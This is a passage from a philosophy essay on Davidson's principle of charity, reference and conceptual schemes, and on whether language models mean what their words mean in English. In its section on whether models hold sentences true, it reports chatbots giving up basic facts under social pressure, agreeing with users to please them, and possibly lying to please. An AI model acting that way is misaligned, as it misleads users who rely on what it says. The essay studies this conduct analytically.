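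An obvious objection is that agreement does not guarantee truth, since two people can share the same superstition. Davidson tried to answer this by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would lead a speaker to accept each sentence, but must still work out what the speaker means and believes. This omniscient interpreter would use the same method as any other interpreter, and so would find that the speaker mostly agreed with them. Since everything the omniscient interpreter believes is true, most of what the speaker believes would have to be true as well.

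The fact that no such interpreter exists is not a very serious problem, because someone who only watched would not change what the speaker believed or whether it was true. A better objection is that an interpreter who knew everything would not need to assume that the speaker was right. If the speaker had been the victim of an elaborate hoax, the interpreter would know and could attribute false beliefs to the speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Davidson came to regret using the example of an all-knowing interpreter and dropped it from later discussions.

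The rest of the case depends on the idea that our simplest beliefs are about what normally causes them. Suppose that someone has spent their whole life in a laboratory, where a device sends signals to their brain, and one kind of signal regularly makes them think "rabbit". Davidson's view implies that this thought is about something in the device, because that is what causes it, and no rabbit ever has. The person is therefore usually right about the device rather than constantly wrong about rabbits. One difficulty is that every belief has many causes, including the light from an object and events in the eye. Davidson later suggested that a second person's response to the same object helps to pick out the relevant cause, an idea he called triangulation.

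McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, uses this result against Davidson. If charity were a condition of having beliefs, nobody could seriously wonder whether the external world or other minds exist, and McGinn finds it absurd that a theory of interpretation could remove these old worries so easily. Davidson wanted to remove them, so he would not have seen this as a defect. But the laboratory case supports McGinn to some extent, because a person who learned the truth about the device would probably feel they had been deceived about nearly everything, not that they had been mostly right about a device they had never heard of.

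Even if Davidson's argument works, it guarantees only that a speaker's beliefs are mostly true as a whole, especially those about ordinary surroundings. A community could still be right about goats, rain and cooking but wrong in everything it says about gods and the causes of illness.

### Agreement, intelligibility or knowledge

Davidson sometimes told interpreters to maximise agreement, or to make speakers right as often as was plausible. The philosopher Richard Grandy showed in 1973 why aiming only for truth would be a mistake. In his example, Paul arrives at a party and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man in front of him is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only man who has a martini is out of sight in the garden, and he is a philosopher. An interpreter who wanted Paul to be right would take him to be talking about the man in the garden.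 But Paul has never seen that man, and it makes much more sense to think that Paul is wrong about the man in front of him.

Grandy proposed that interpreters should instead attribute beliefs and desires related to each other and to the world much as ours are. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, similarly contrasts crude charity with a sophisticated kind, which attributes the attitudes that would be reasonable for someone who had lived the speaker's life, including errors if appearances had often been deceptive. Davidson largely agreed, but preferred to speak of making speakers intelligible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the formula about maximising agreement misleading for this reason.

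Timothy Williamson has argued that interpreters should maximise knowledge instead. Suppose a man looks at a closed box and says something we can't yet translate. He might be saying that the box is shut, or that there is a coin inside. If there is a coin inside, both translations make him right. But he can see that the box is shut and can't know about the coin, so the first translation is better. Williamson's principle explains why lucky truths count for so little. It helps less when the speaker lacks knowledge under either translation. Paul's false belief about the man with the glass isn't knowledge, so we still have to ask which mistakes would be reasonable.

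All these versions pose a problem for the study of bad reasoning. If interpreters must find speakers rational, an anthropologist or psychologist who reports widespread irrationality would seem to have translated wrongly. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, answers that researchers need charity for a first rough translation, which they can then use to discover errors of reasoning. This fits the example of the woman at dusk, since the interpreter could identify her mistake only after learning "sanu" and "miko" from her correct remarks. Henderson gives charity a more limited role than Davidson, who thought it governed every later revision too.

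People also say things they don't believe. Lewis complained that Davidson had concentrated on language and neglected the desires that lead people to speak. He added a principle of truthfulness, that speakers are generally willing to assert only what they think very probably true. He also added a principle that people's beliefs and desires should give them reasons for what they do. If the woman wanted to sell a dog and had only a goat to offer, her remark at dusk might have been a lie. Knowing what she wanted would help an interpreter tell a lie from a mistake, but the interpreter can't learn that from her ten remarks.

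### Reassigning every name

Even if an interpreter has used charity to work out when every sentence of a language is true, the words in those sentences could still, it seems, refer to almost anything. A language that talks about only three things, the cities of Rome, Paris and Oslo, is enough to show this. We can reinterpret every name and predicate by replacing Rome with Paris, Paris with Oslo and Oslo with Rome in the things it ordinarily applies to. Each sentence is still true in the same circumstances as before.

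| Expression | Ordinary reading | Shifted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "Rome" | Rome | Paris |
| "Paris" | Paris | Oslo |
| "Oslo" | Oslo | Rome |
| "is in Italy" | true of Rome | true of Paris |
| "is north of" | true of Paris and Rome, Oslo and Paris, Oslo and Rome | true of Oslo and Paris, Rome and Oslo, Rome and Paris |

In the last row, the order of each pair matters. On the ordinary reading, Paris is north of Rome, but Rome is not north of Paris.

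On the shifted reading, "Rome is in Italy" is still true, because "Rome" now refers to Paris and "is in Italy" is now true of Paris. "Oslo is north of Rome" is also still true, because the names now refer to Rome and Paris, in that order, and "is north of" is now true of that pair. "Paris is in Italy" is still false, because "Paris" now refers to Oslo and "is in Italy" is not now true of Oslo. Longer sentences made with words like "not", "and" and "something" depend on the same names and predicates, so their truth values don't change either.

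This works for any language of this kind, however many things it talks about. Let f be a function that replaces each thing with something else from the same collection, never using the same replacement twice. If a name referred to n, it now refers to f(n). If a predicate was true of x, it is now true of f(x), and of nothing else. Then

f(n) is one of the things the new predicate is true of if and only if n was one of the things the old predicate was true of.

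So every simple sentence keeps its truth value. This is the permutation argument, so called because a permutation is a rearrangement.

As it stands, the table preserves only the sentences' current truth values. If Rome left Italy, "Rome is in Italy" would become false on the ordinary reading, but it would stay true on the shifted reading, which would still list Paris. The list can be replaced with a rule that "is in Italy" is true of whatever city replaces a city in Italy. Then if Rome left Italy, Paris would no longer meet this condition, and the sentence would be false on both readings. In Davidson's own example, everything shifts 100 miles south, so "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" is true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.

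Pointing does not settle what a word refers to, because a speaker who points at something also has to say something about it. In *Davidson on reference*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2012) describes someone who holds up a ball, pokes it and says "that". The word could refer to the Titanic, as long as we reinterpret everything the person says about "that" to match.

Davidson concluded that there is no fact about what a single word refers to, only about when whole sentences are true. Jackman, in *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle*, thinks Davidson drew this conclusion too quickly, because an interpreter's theory of truth is part of a larger theory of how people behave. It is far from obvious that a theory of truth that reassigned words' referents would fit into that larger theory equally well.

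Worked out step by step, the shifted theory says that "Rome is in Italy" is true if and only if the city that replaces Rome is one that replaces a city in Italy. One could be strict and reject the theory because the condition should simply be that Rome is in Italy, even though the two conditions are obviously equivalent. In *Permutations and Foster Problems*, Williams points out that accepting the principle the permutation argument needs brings back the problem of "Marie is sleeping and the earth moves". But being strict doesn't by itself restore a single reading. The interpreter observes that people hold "Rome is in Italy" true when Rome is in Italy, and could describe the same observation in the shifted terms. We would need some reason to prefer the ordinary description.

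### Celsius and Fahrenheit

Davidson thought that this kind of indeterminacy was harmless. Someone who says it is 50 degrees Fahrenheit outside agrees with someone who says it is 10 degrees Celsius. Both scales record the same facts about which days are warmer and by how much, and having two scales does not make temperature any less real. Davidson held that, in the same way, all the theories that fit a speaker capture the same pattern in what the speaker says and does. He thought that meaning consists in this pattern, so he rejected Quine's view that indeterminacy leaves no facts about meaning.

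The comparison also explains why an interpreter can't combine parts of different theories. Someone who took "Rome" to refer to Paris but kept the usual meaning of "is in Italy" would get the wrong truth value for "Rome is in Italy", just as someone who read 50 degrees Fahrenheit as 50 degrees Celsius would get the wrong temperature.

Ludwig doubts the comparison with temperature scales. We can measure temperature on different scales because numbers have more structure than we need, so we can choose a starting point and a unit. For the comparison to hold, the interpreter's language would have to be richer than the speaker's in a similar way. But the interpreter is also a speaker, and someone else could apply the permutation argument to the interpreter's words. If the interpreter's word "Rome" refers to nothing in particular, it is hard to see how the interpreter could use it to state one theory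 rather than another.

Davidson also suggested that two theories that seem to conflict are really about two languages. On this view, "Rome" refers to Rome in one language and to Paris in the other. Williams replies that nothing about a speaker could settle which language they are using, since all the evidence fits both. He thinks Davidson might have done better to treat theories of reference as useful tools that need not be true, as some philosophers treat mathematics.

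Whatever the right account of reference is, the permutation argument makes no difference to ordinary communication. Both readings agree about when every sentence is true, so someone who follows directions to "Rome" ends up in the same place on either. With another kind of indeterminacy, the interpretations disagree about whether a sentence is true. Suppose someone calls emeralds "blue". We could say that the person means green by "blue" and is right about emeralds, or that the person means blue and is wrong about them. Davidson thought that an interpreter could choose either and adjust the rest of the interpretation to fit.

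More evidence can often help with such cases. If the person also calls grass "blue" and the sky "green", they have probably swapped the words. If they use both words as we do except when describing emeralds, they may have a false belief about emeralds, or may have seen only fakes. Davidson claims that some choices of this kind would remain even after all the evidence was in. The temperature comparison is weaker here, because switching between Fahrenheit and Celsius never changes whether it is freezing outside.

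### Natural properties

Lewis thought radical indeterminacy was false because our words obviously have fairly definite meanings. He inferred that something besides fitting the evidence must help decide between interpretations. He proposed that some properties are more natural than others, which makes them easier to refer to and think about. In *Naturalness*, Dorr and Hawthorne give the example of being negatively charged, which is much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon.

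The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" is a less obvious case. In one version, a thing is grue before some future date if it is green, and after that date if it is blue. Until then, the emeralds people call "green" are also grue, so past use of the word cannot show whether they mean green or grue. On Lewis's view they mean green, because green things resemble each other in a way that grue things do not.

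Lewis applied the same idea to what people want. A woman who looks after her health seems to want a long life. But her behaviour may fit equally well with a desire to live a long time unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. Lewis argued that charity should include a presumption against attributing such strange desires, so that attributing one requires special evidence that an ordinary desire doesn't need. The presumption can be overturned, because someone could form a strange desire on purpose.

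Naturalness also gives a reason to reject the shifted readings. An area 100 miles south of Rome has no sharp boundary of its own, whereas a city has at least a rough one. Paris is as good a thing to refer to as Rome, but the shift from Rome to Paris requires a worse predicate, because being a city that replaces a city in Italy is much less natural than being in Italy. The same approach favours rabbits over undetached rabbit parts as the meaning of "gavagai".

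Putnam had already objected to any attempt to fix what words refer to by adding a further condition. If we say that words refer to natural things, then "natural" and "refer" are just more words, and someone can reinterpret them too. Lewis replied that if some properties really are more natural than others, this helps determine what our words mean whether or not anyone says so.

Williams shows that simplicity alone is not enough to get the same result. "'Rome' refers to Rome" is simpler than anything involving replacements, but we could invent a short name for the replacement city and a short word for being the replacement of a city in Italy. The shifted theory would then look just as simple as the ordinary one. To rule out these new words, we need some reason to prefer one vocabulary. Lewis's reason is that the basic words of the preferred vocabulary stand for fundamental properties.

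Whether this is convincing depends largely on whether one believes that properties have an objective ranking. Dorr and Hawthorne report that some philosophers took up Lewis's idea with enthusiasm, while others thought it a grave turn for the worse. The idea is also more useful for some words than for others. It gives a good reason to think that "green" does not mean grue. It is much less clear that it could help settle whether "rude" covers swearing among close friends, since both understandings of the word are ordinary and neither is obviously closer to a natural division in the world.

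## Whether charity applies to a language model

If interpreters must find a speaker largely right, Davidson's principle of charity seems to offer a quick argument that chatbots mean what people mean:

1. If a speaker means something by their words, an interpreter could in principle work out what.
2. An interpreter can do this only with charity, by finding the speaker largely consistent and largely right about the world.
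3. Reading a language model's English as ordinary English makes the model largely consistent and largely right.
4. So the model mostly means by its words what English speakers mean by them.

The argument has some force. If a chatbot meant Oslo by "Paris" and otherwise used words as we do, it would be claiming that the Eiffel Tower is in Oslo and making thousands of similarly absurd claims. We make much better sense of what it writes if we read its words as ordinary English.

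But the argument assumes that the model is a speaker. An encyclopedia is also mostly right when read as ordinary English, yet it doesn't mean anything by its words, although its writers did. Davidson did not use charity to argue that machines mean what we do. In two essays from 1990, included in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), he asks what a machine would need before it could think, and he concludes that conversation alone could not show that it meant anything.

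### Interpreting a system one can open up

Davidson fully accepted the claim about interpretability, writing that "what we could not interpret is not thought". Someone who thinks models track features that people have no concept of might disagree. The disagreement matters less for words like "harm", because people already have an interpretation of "harm" and only need to know whether it fits the model.

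Interpreting a model less clearly requires charity than interpreting a person does. An interpreter of a person has little to go on besides speech and behaviour, but researchers can read every number inside a network. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who starts from behaviour alone, with David Lewis's, who starts from all the physical facts. Lewis's approach allows evidence from inside a model.

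Davidson doubted that such evidence could replace interpretation. He argued that someone who copied a person molecule by molecule could know everything about the copy's physics and chemistry and still not know what it was thinking. Research on models faces a similar difficulty. To show that an internal state is about dogs, researchers usually check that it is active when the text is about dogs. If it is sometimes active for wolves too, they have to decide whether the model has made a mistake or the state is about something broader than dogs. Charity helps an interpreter make the same kind of decision about a word.

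### Whether a model holds sentences true

An interpreter's evidence begins with the sentences a speaker holds true. Chatbots assert sentences, but they may assert the opposite when the prompt is reworded, the user objects, or someone asks them to play a part.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested how firmly models stand by basic facts. They pressed eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors available in February 2026, to accept that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. Each conversation had 20 turns, and the user tried a different tactic in each turn without offering any evidence about the fact in question. For example, the user appealed to friendship, or argued that a model can't really know anything because all it has is training data.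 The researchers ran each conversation five times.

Every model could be made to give way, either by accepting a falsehood or by declining to judge. The older models usually did so within three to eight turns. One DeepSeek model declared that the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and to stop hiding behind its training data. Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship but eventually gave in to sceptical arguments.

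This is weaker evidence than it sounds that models don't hold sentences true. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as giving way at a turn if, in any of the five runs, it accepted the falsehood or declined to judge. They were also looking for core beliefs, which a speaker keeps even when they can't answer a challenge, and people hold many things true that they would not defend in this way. They did not try the same conversations on people, some of whom might also give way to humour a persistent stranger.

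Why a speaker changes position matters more to an interpreter. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* discusses the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that someone believes a claim only if they could give it up in response to strong evidence against it. A model behaves as a believer should if it drops a claim because the user produces a good photograph, but not if it does so because the user wants a friend. Sharma and colleagues, cited by Sokol and colleagues, found that models tend to agree with whatever position a user states, probably because the people who rated answers during training liked agreement.

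One way to test whether a model has beliefs is to see whether attributing them to it helps predict its answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single number from a model's answers, treated it as a degree of belief, and checked whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For example, a model's degree of belief that it will rain should help predict both which bets it would take and whether it would advise carrying an umbrella. They found that this kind of prediction generally works better for more capable models, and that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, which is close to what Davidson's interpreter needs.

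The evidence is probably better for some words than for others. In another study that Sokol and colleagues cite, Moore and colleagues asked models the same questions in different wordings and languages. The models answered fairly consistently on simple factual topics but less so on controversial ones. An interpreter would therefore have firmer evidence about "goat" than about "harm", because people disagree about many hard cases of harm.

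Role-play is a harder problem, because an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" doesn't hold the sentence true. After GPT-4o, an older model, accepted that the Earth was flat, it described the horizon as an edge and the sun as a lamp moving across a ceiling. Someone who believed the Earth was flat might draw these conclusions, but so might someone pretending to believe it.

An interpreter can check what people say against what they do. As Stokhof explains in *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics*, Davidson's interpreter can catch even a constant liar, because people can't fully control the link between their words and their actions. If a chatbot only writes, an interpreter can check its words only against its other words. An agent also acts, so if it says that a program works but keeps rewriting it, an interpreter has some reason to doubt that it holds the sentence true.

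Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with beliefs of its own. Or perhaps the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and some of its answers are lies. Neither reply helps the charity argument much. If every conversation has a new speaker, an interpreter has very little evidence about each. If the model lies to please, the interpreter can't tell which sentences it holds true.

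Still, the meanings of a model's words may be more stable than its opinions. We can recognise "The Earth is flat" as the model giving in only if "Earth" and "flat" still have their usual meanings. Results like those of Sokol and colleagues are a problem for anyone who relies on a model's statements, but they presuppose that we know what those statements mean.

### Agreement that imitation would produce anyway

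Developers train a language model to predict what people write, so it would agree with people about most things whether or not its words were connected to the world. Even if the model holds sentences true, it is therefore unclear how much its agreement with us shows about what it means by them.

Let T be the hypothesis that a model's words are tied to the world roughly as ours are. Let I be the hypothesis that the model only reproduces patterns in human text, and let A be the observation that it agrees with us about ordinary matters. By Bayes's theorem,

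P(T | A) / P(I | A) = [P(A | T) / P(A | I)] × [P(T) / P(I)].

Suppose the probability of agreement is 0.95 if T is true and 0.94 if I is true. Observing agreement then multiplies the odds in favour of T by only about 1.01. The probabilities would be much further apart for a stranger from an unknown community who had never read our books, because the stranger would be unlikely to agree with us by copying.

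Shared mistakes make this problem worse. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas point out in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that interpreters judge what is true from their own standpoint. If a model learned a popular error from the same books as the interpreter, the interpreter will count the error in the model's favour.

A follower of Davidson could reply that this misunderstands charity. An interpreter has to assume a good deal of agreement before she can identify what a speaker is saying, so she can't first observe agreement and then infer shared meaning from it. That may be the right way to interpret a speaker, but it doesn't establish that a language model is a speaker.

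A better reply is that imitation and meaning are compatible. Children learn to say "dog" partly by copying adults, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that much of human thought also involves recognising patterns. Learning to predict can also lead a network to track the hidden state behind its data, as it did with Othello-GPT. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Shai and colleagues, who trained networks only on sequences produced by a hidden process. The networks developed internal states that matched what an ideal observer would believe about the process. So a model trained to imitate could have words that are tied to the world, though its agreement with us is poor evidence that it does.

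Cases that nobody has written about provide better evidence. Suppose someone puts a mug in front of a model's camera, asks where it is, then moves it and asks again. Old text about mugs can't by itself explain two correct answers. If that result has a probability of 0.9 under T and 0.1 under I, it multiplies the odds of T over I by nine.

### What Turing's test leaves out

Davidson thought that an interpreter needs evidence of this kind. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing suggested asking how well computers could play this game instead of whether they could think. In his essay "Turing's Test", Davidson changed the game so that the interrogator questions only one object and has to decide whether it is thinking.

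If the object writes good English and seems to know a lot about the world, Davidson accepts that this can't be an accident and that thought must be responsible for its answers. But the thought may not be the object's own. A programmer could have understood how words relate to things and then given the machine only rules that relate words to other words. The sentences on the screen would then have a meaning supplied by the programmer. Nobody writes such rules for a language model, but one can similarly suspect that the thought behind its answers belongs to the people who wrote its training text.

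Davidson describes two ways to find out what someone means. We can see that they are a person and infer that they learned to speak in the usual way, through contact with the things that words describe. Or we can watch what in the world causes them to say what they say. Turing's test prevents the interrogator from doing either. Davidson objected that the test shows the interrogator too little of what can be observed from the outside, whereas critics had complained that Turing looked only at outward behaviour. He wanted the interrogator to be able to watch the machine respond to things that they could both observe.

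Even that would not settle what the machine means, because Davidson thinks meaning also depends on the speaker's past. He imagines animals called "cogs" that look exactly like dogs. Someone who had learned the word "dog" from cogs alone would be mistaken if they called a real dog a "dog", even though they would say the same things as the rest of us. Similarly, a computer with sensors might say "That's a dog" whenever a dog was near, only because someone had programmed it to. Davidson says a computer that has never experienced a dog can't mean dog by the word.

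Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, emphasises that Davidson did not claim that machines could never think, or that we could never know whether they did. She applies his view to language models and concludes that, until they share observable surroundings with us, we have no good way to tell whether they think. Davidson's own requirement is stronger in one respect, because he thought a machine needed the right history to mean anything, as well as for us to find out what it meant.

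In the other essay, "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson adds that a thinker needs many beliefs to have any. A computer that lists a Tuesday flight from Turin to London doesn't know when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day. This was a fair description of computers in 1990, but current models can answer questions about all of these things and explain how the answers are connected. If they fall short of Davidson's standard, the likelier reason is their history.

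### Triangulation

Verheggen (2017), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, explains why Davidson thought meaning required a shared world. On his view, a speaker's most basic words are about whatever typically causes the speaker to use them. But when a child says "table", the causes also include the table's surface, its colour and the light reaching the child's eyes, so something has to single out the table as what the word is about.

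Davidson's answer was triangulation, in which two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other's responses. A child says "table" when there is a table, and a parent responds to the same table. The parent notices that the child reacts in similar ways to things the parent also finds similar, and the child notices the parent's reactions. If we trace the causes of each person's response, the two lines meet at the table, not in either person's eyes. When the child calls a bench a "table" and the parent disagrees, the child can begin to grasp that how things seem can differ from how they are.

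As Verheggen stresses, Davidson thought that if someone had never interacted with anyone, there would be no fact about what they were talking about, not just that we would need a second person to discover it. Triangulation doesn't fully support this strong claim. Two people looking at a table are also looking at the same surface and the same colour, so triangulation alone doesn't settle which of these they are talking about. Verheggen says that the two must interact through language, which would help to narrow it down, but then triangulation can't explain how anyone first comes to have a language.

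When a user tells a text-only chatbot that their table wobbles, the table causes the user's words, but the model responds only to those words, so the text is the only thing they both respond to. People who write letters to each other are in a similar position, but each of them has already learned about tables with other people.

Training on human ratings comes closer to triangulation, because when a rater has checked the facts, those facts affect the model through the rating. But the model receives only the rating and cannot check the evidence itself, whereas a child can look at the bench again.

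### Swampman and the brain in a vat

Davidson applied the same demand for a history to Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance. In "Representation and Interpretation" the copy is of Davidson himself, and it seems to recognise his friends and answers questions in what sounds like English. Davidson believed Swampman had no thoughts, because it had never had any dealings with the things it seemed to be talking about. He didn't think an odd origin or an unusual material prevents something from thinking, and he said he would not change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips.

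On Davidson's own view, Swampman is a counterexample to the charity argument. Interpreting its words as ordinary English makes it as consistent and as correct as Davidson was, yet he holds that it means nothing by them. An interpreter who didn't know that lightning had created Swampman could converse with it without difficulty. Davidson can reply that a fully informed interpreter would also know its history, but then coherence and agreement with the interpreter are not enough by themselves to establish meaning.

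A language model is not in Swampman's position, because its history includes many sentences that people wrote about real things. It is unclear whether this is the right kind of history. Davidson says that a thought about squid must somehow trace back causally to squid, and a model's use of "squid" does trace back to squid, through the writing of marine biologists and cooks. He also says that a computer can know something about dogs only if someone's knowledge of dogs played a role in its history, and that even this may not be enough. He admits that he can't say exactly what history each kind of thought requires.

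Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, objects that something without the right history lacks some concepts but can still think. In his example, a sandstorm happens to assemble a double of a man called John. The double can't think about Plato, because nothing connects it to Plato, but it doesn't follow that it can't think at all. A brain in a vat could dream, and dreaming is a kind of thinking even when the dream is about nothing real. It could also be as good at mathematics as anyone. Kuczynski thinks it could even have the concept of a leg, because having that concept only requires knowing what legs do.

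This is persuasive about a brain in a vat, which most people agree can dream, but less so about a language model, since whether a model thinks is part of the dispute. But if Kuczynski is right, a lack of contact with the world affects some words more than others. "Consent" seems more like "leg" than like "Plato", because what makes something consent is largely its function, which is to permit what would otherwise be a wrong. A model that had never had contact with anyone might then be better placed to mean consent by "consent" than to mean squid by "squid". Davidson could answer that "permit" and "wrong" need ties to the world too, and that a word's function explains its meaning only if the words that describe the function already have meanings.

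### Cameras, files and other shared objects

Goldstein and Levinstein call the objection that language models lack senses fragile, because it doesn't apply to models that take in images or control robots. PaLM-E, a 2023 Google system that combined a language model with a robot arm, could pick up a bag of crisps from a counter when asked. Davidson's interrogator could stand in the kitchen, swap the crisps for an apple, and see what the arm did and what the system said.

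Triangulation doesn't require a camera. Quandt, in *AI in society*, adapts the idea to people who work with machines. Each partner responds both to an object and to the other's response to it. He treats this as a matter of degree, so he doesn't have to decide first whether the machine really thinks. A robot vacuum cleaner does poorly by this standard. It picks up soil, crumbs and fur without distinguishing between them, so its behaviour gives us little reason to say it has a concept of dirt.

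A coding agent can give an interpreter the kind of evidence that a text-only conversation lacks for words like "file", "test" and "error". Suppose an agent and a programmer are looking at a program that fails a test. The agent attributes the failure to one line, and the programmer suspects another. The agent then inspects the line the programmer suspects, changes its diagnosis and fixes the fault. Each has responded to the same file and to the other's response, and the test could have shown either of them to be wrong.

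Two limits remain. The first is that Davidson required a thinker to have learned from its dealings with the world, while Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents that begin each session with no memory of the last. Training on images or on the results of an agent's actions provides some of the history Davidson required, but attaching a camera to a finished model does not, just as connecting SayCan's model to a robot did not. The second is that some things people talk about are harder to share than a file. A camera can show a model that one person is pushing another, but not whether the push was an assault or part of a rugby match.

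The concept of consent may be easier to share with an AI agent than one would expect, because people give and refuse agents permission all the time. If an agent asks whether it may delete a folder and the user says no, both can respond to the refusal, and the user can check whether the folder is still there. This covers only a small part of what people mean by "consent", but it gives the agent more than reading about consent would.

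### Belief as whatever explains behaviour

Davidson made meaning depend on history, but a theory based on interpretation need not. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which we treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that such an interpretation assigns to it if the interpretation explains and predicts its behaviour well enough across a wide range of cases. On this view, Swampman thinks as soon as it exists, even though it has no history.

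One worry about treating a language model as an agent is that a system that only produces text can't do enough to count as one. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs and desires. They also cite experiments with games about dividing money, in which GPT-4 tended to ask for less as the responder if it had previously been the proposer. Coding agents are better evidence of agency, because they divide a task into steps, test their work and revise their plans when something fails.

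One objection to attributing desires to the agents is that users set their goals. This seems weak, since employees also take on goals that someone else has set. A more serious objection is that the agents' behaviour may come from a patchwork of training, developers' instructions and users' requests, with no single set of desires behind it. An interpretation that needs a new set of desires for every prompt doesn't explain much. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question is still open.

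Chalmers has proposed a more cautious view called quasi-interpretivism. If we can interpret a system's behavior as believing something, the system has a quasi-belief, and we can leave open whether this is a real belief. If we extended this view to meaning, the charity argument would show only that a model quasi-means what we do by most of its words, which is to say that ordinary English is the best guide to how it will use them. That would be enough for many practical purposes, without settling whether models have minds.

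In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita argues that interpretationism assigns mental states far too freely. It implies that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, and perhaps that a robot vacuum wants a clean floor. Such descriptions may predict behaviour well, but they suggest that the machine has the kinds of states people and animals have. DeVita also rejects quasi-beliefs, which he thinks are psychological in name only and could distract us from whatever unfamiliar states a model has.

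The vacuum is a weak objection because a few facts about its sensors and rules predict its movements just as well as assuming it has desires. Nobody has a comparably short mechanical explanation that predicts what a coding agent will do next. Goldstein and Levinstein also allow that these conditions come in degrees, and that language models meet them more fully than a Roomba does.

DeVita proposes describing models in neutral terms instead, which avoids suggesting that they have a human psychology. His diagrams show a model using stored information to turn a query into an output, and they include a number for the model's certainty when a state resembles belief. But we can't learn what the output means from such a diagram. If the output is "the patient consented", someone still has to work out whether "consented" means what it does when a doctor says it.

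### What "mostly" leaves out

Even if the charity argument survives all these objections, its conclusion is only that a model *mostly* means what we mean. If a model used 20,000 words and shared our meaning for 99% of them, it would differ from us on 200, and we couldn't use the argument to identify them. Davidson said much the same about people. A speaker's attitudes can differ from ours only so far before we stop being able to make sense of them, but that limit is vague and doesn't guarantee that we share any particular attitude.

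He did extend charity to values. He thought that interpreters must find a speaker's preferences largely consistent and in many ways like their own, and that disagreements about general principles are usually harder to make sense of than disagreements about particular acts. If a model wrote that harm is delightful and that people should always seek it, we would doubt that it was talking about harm. But a model can agree that harm is bad and that consent matters, and still differ from us about what counts as harm or consent.

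An invented example shows how little the overall score reveals. Suppose an interpreter collects 10,000 of a model's sentences, of which 20 say whether someone consented to something. In five of those 20, the model wrote that a customer had consented when a company shared the customer's data on the basis of a pre-ticked box on a form the customer never saw. Suppose also that the other 9,995 sentences are correct.

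| Sentences | Number | If "consent" means informed agreement | If "consent" means not objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| On other subjects | 9,980 | Right | Right |
| About people who openly agreed or refused | 15 | Right | Right |
| About the ticked box | 5 | Wrong | Right |

If we read all of the model's words as ordinary English, it is right 99.95% of the time, which easily satisfies the third step of the charity argument. But it is wrong in every case where the two meanings of "consent" give different answers. Charity may even be a reason to read this one word in its unusual sense, since the model's five otherwise unexplained mistakes would then be true statements.

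The interpreter could check what the model meant by "consent" by reminding it that the customer never saw the form. If the model withdraws its statement, it probably meant informed agreement and had overlooked a fact. If it replies that this makes no difference because the customer never objected, it probably meant something else. But a model that gives way to please the user might withdraw the statement whatever it had meant.

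## Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

A model that took "consent" to mean not objecting would differ from us over one word. Some people suspect a much larger difference, that models divide up the world in a way people could never understand. A conceptual scheme, as philosophers use the term, is a supposed way of organising experience or the world that other speakers might not share. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make good sense of this idea, even when applied to people.

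Davidson's targets included the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who thought that Hopi, a Native American language, contained a view of the world too foreign to match up with English. Another was the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who wrote that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution live in different worlds. Some relativists add that what is real or true depends on a person's conceptual scheme. Davidson pointed out that Whorf used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant, and that Kuhn described the old science in the language of the new. Readers can follow these explanations, so the differences can't be as deep as Whorf and Kuhn suggested.

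### Schemes as languages

Davidson associates each conceptual scheme with a set of languages that can all be translated into one another. Speakers of English and Italian may share a scheme, because each language can be translated into the other. Two speakers have different schemes only if their languages can't be.

People can change their words without changing their conceptual scheme. Davidson imagines that he is Minister of Scientific Language and tells people to talk about physiological states instead of feelings and thoughts. Someone who obeys may still mean by the new phrases what they used to mean by "sad" or "hopeful". People can also keep their old words but use them in new ways. So a model's choice of words, whether fluent English or strange jargon, is not by itself evidence of whether it shares our scheme.

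Davidson then asks whether there could be a language of which we could translate no significant part. His argument that we can't make sense of this goes roughly as follows:

1. If we can't translate something, we need some other reason to call it a language.
2. The reason people usually give is that it organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
3. Anything that organises the world or experience must pick out many of the same things that our language does, so we could translate a good deal of it.
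4. To fit all the evidence is simply to be true, and we don't understand truth in a language apart from translation.
5. So we could never have good reason to say that something was a language but wholly untranslatable.

Davidson was tempted to argue more quickly that any evidence that we can't interpret an activity is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. He thought this was true, but he didn't want to assume it, because assuming it would come close to defining a language as something we can translate.

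### Organising and fitting

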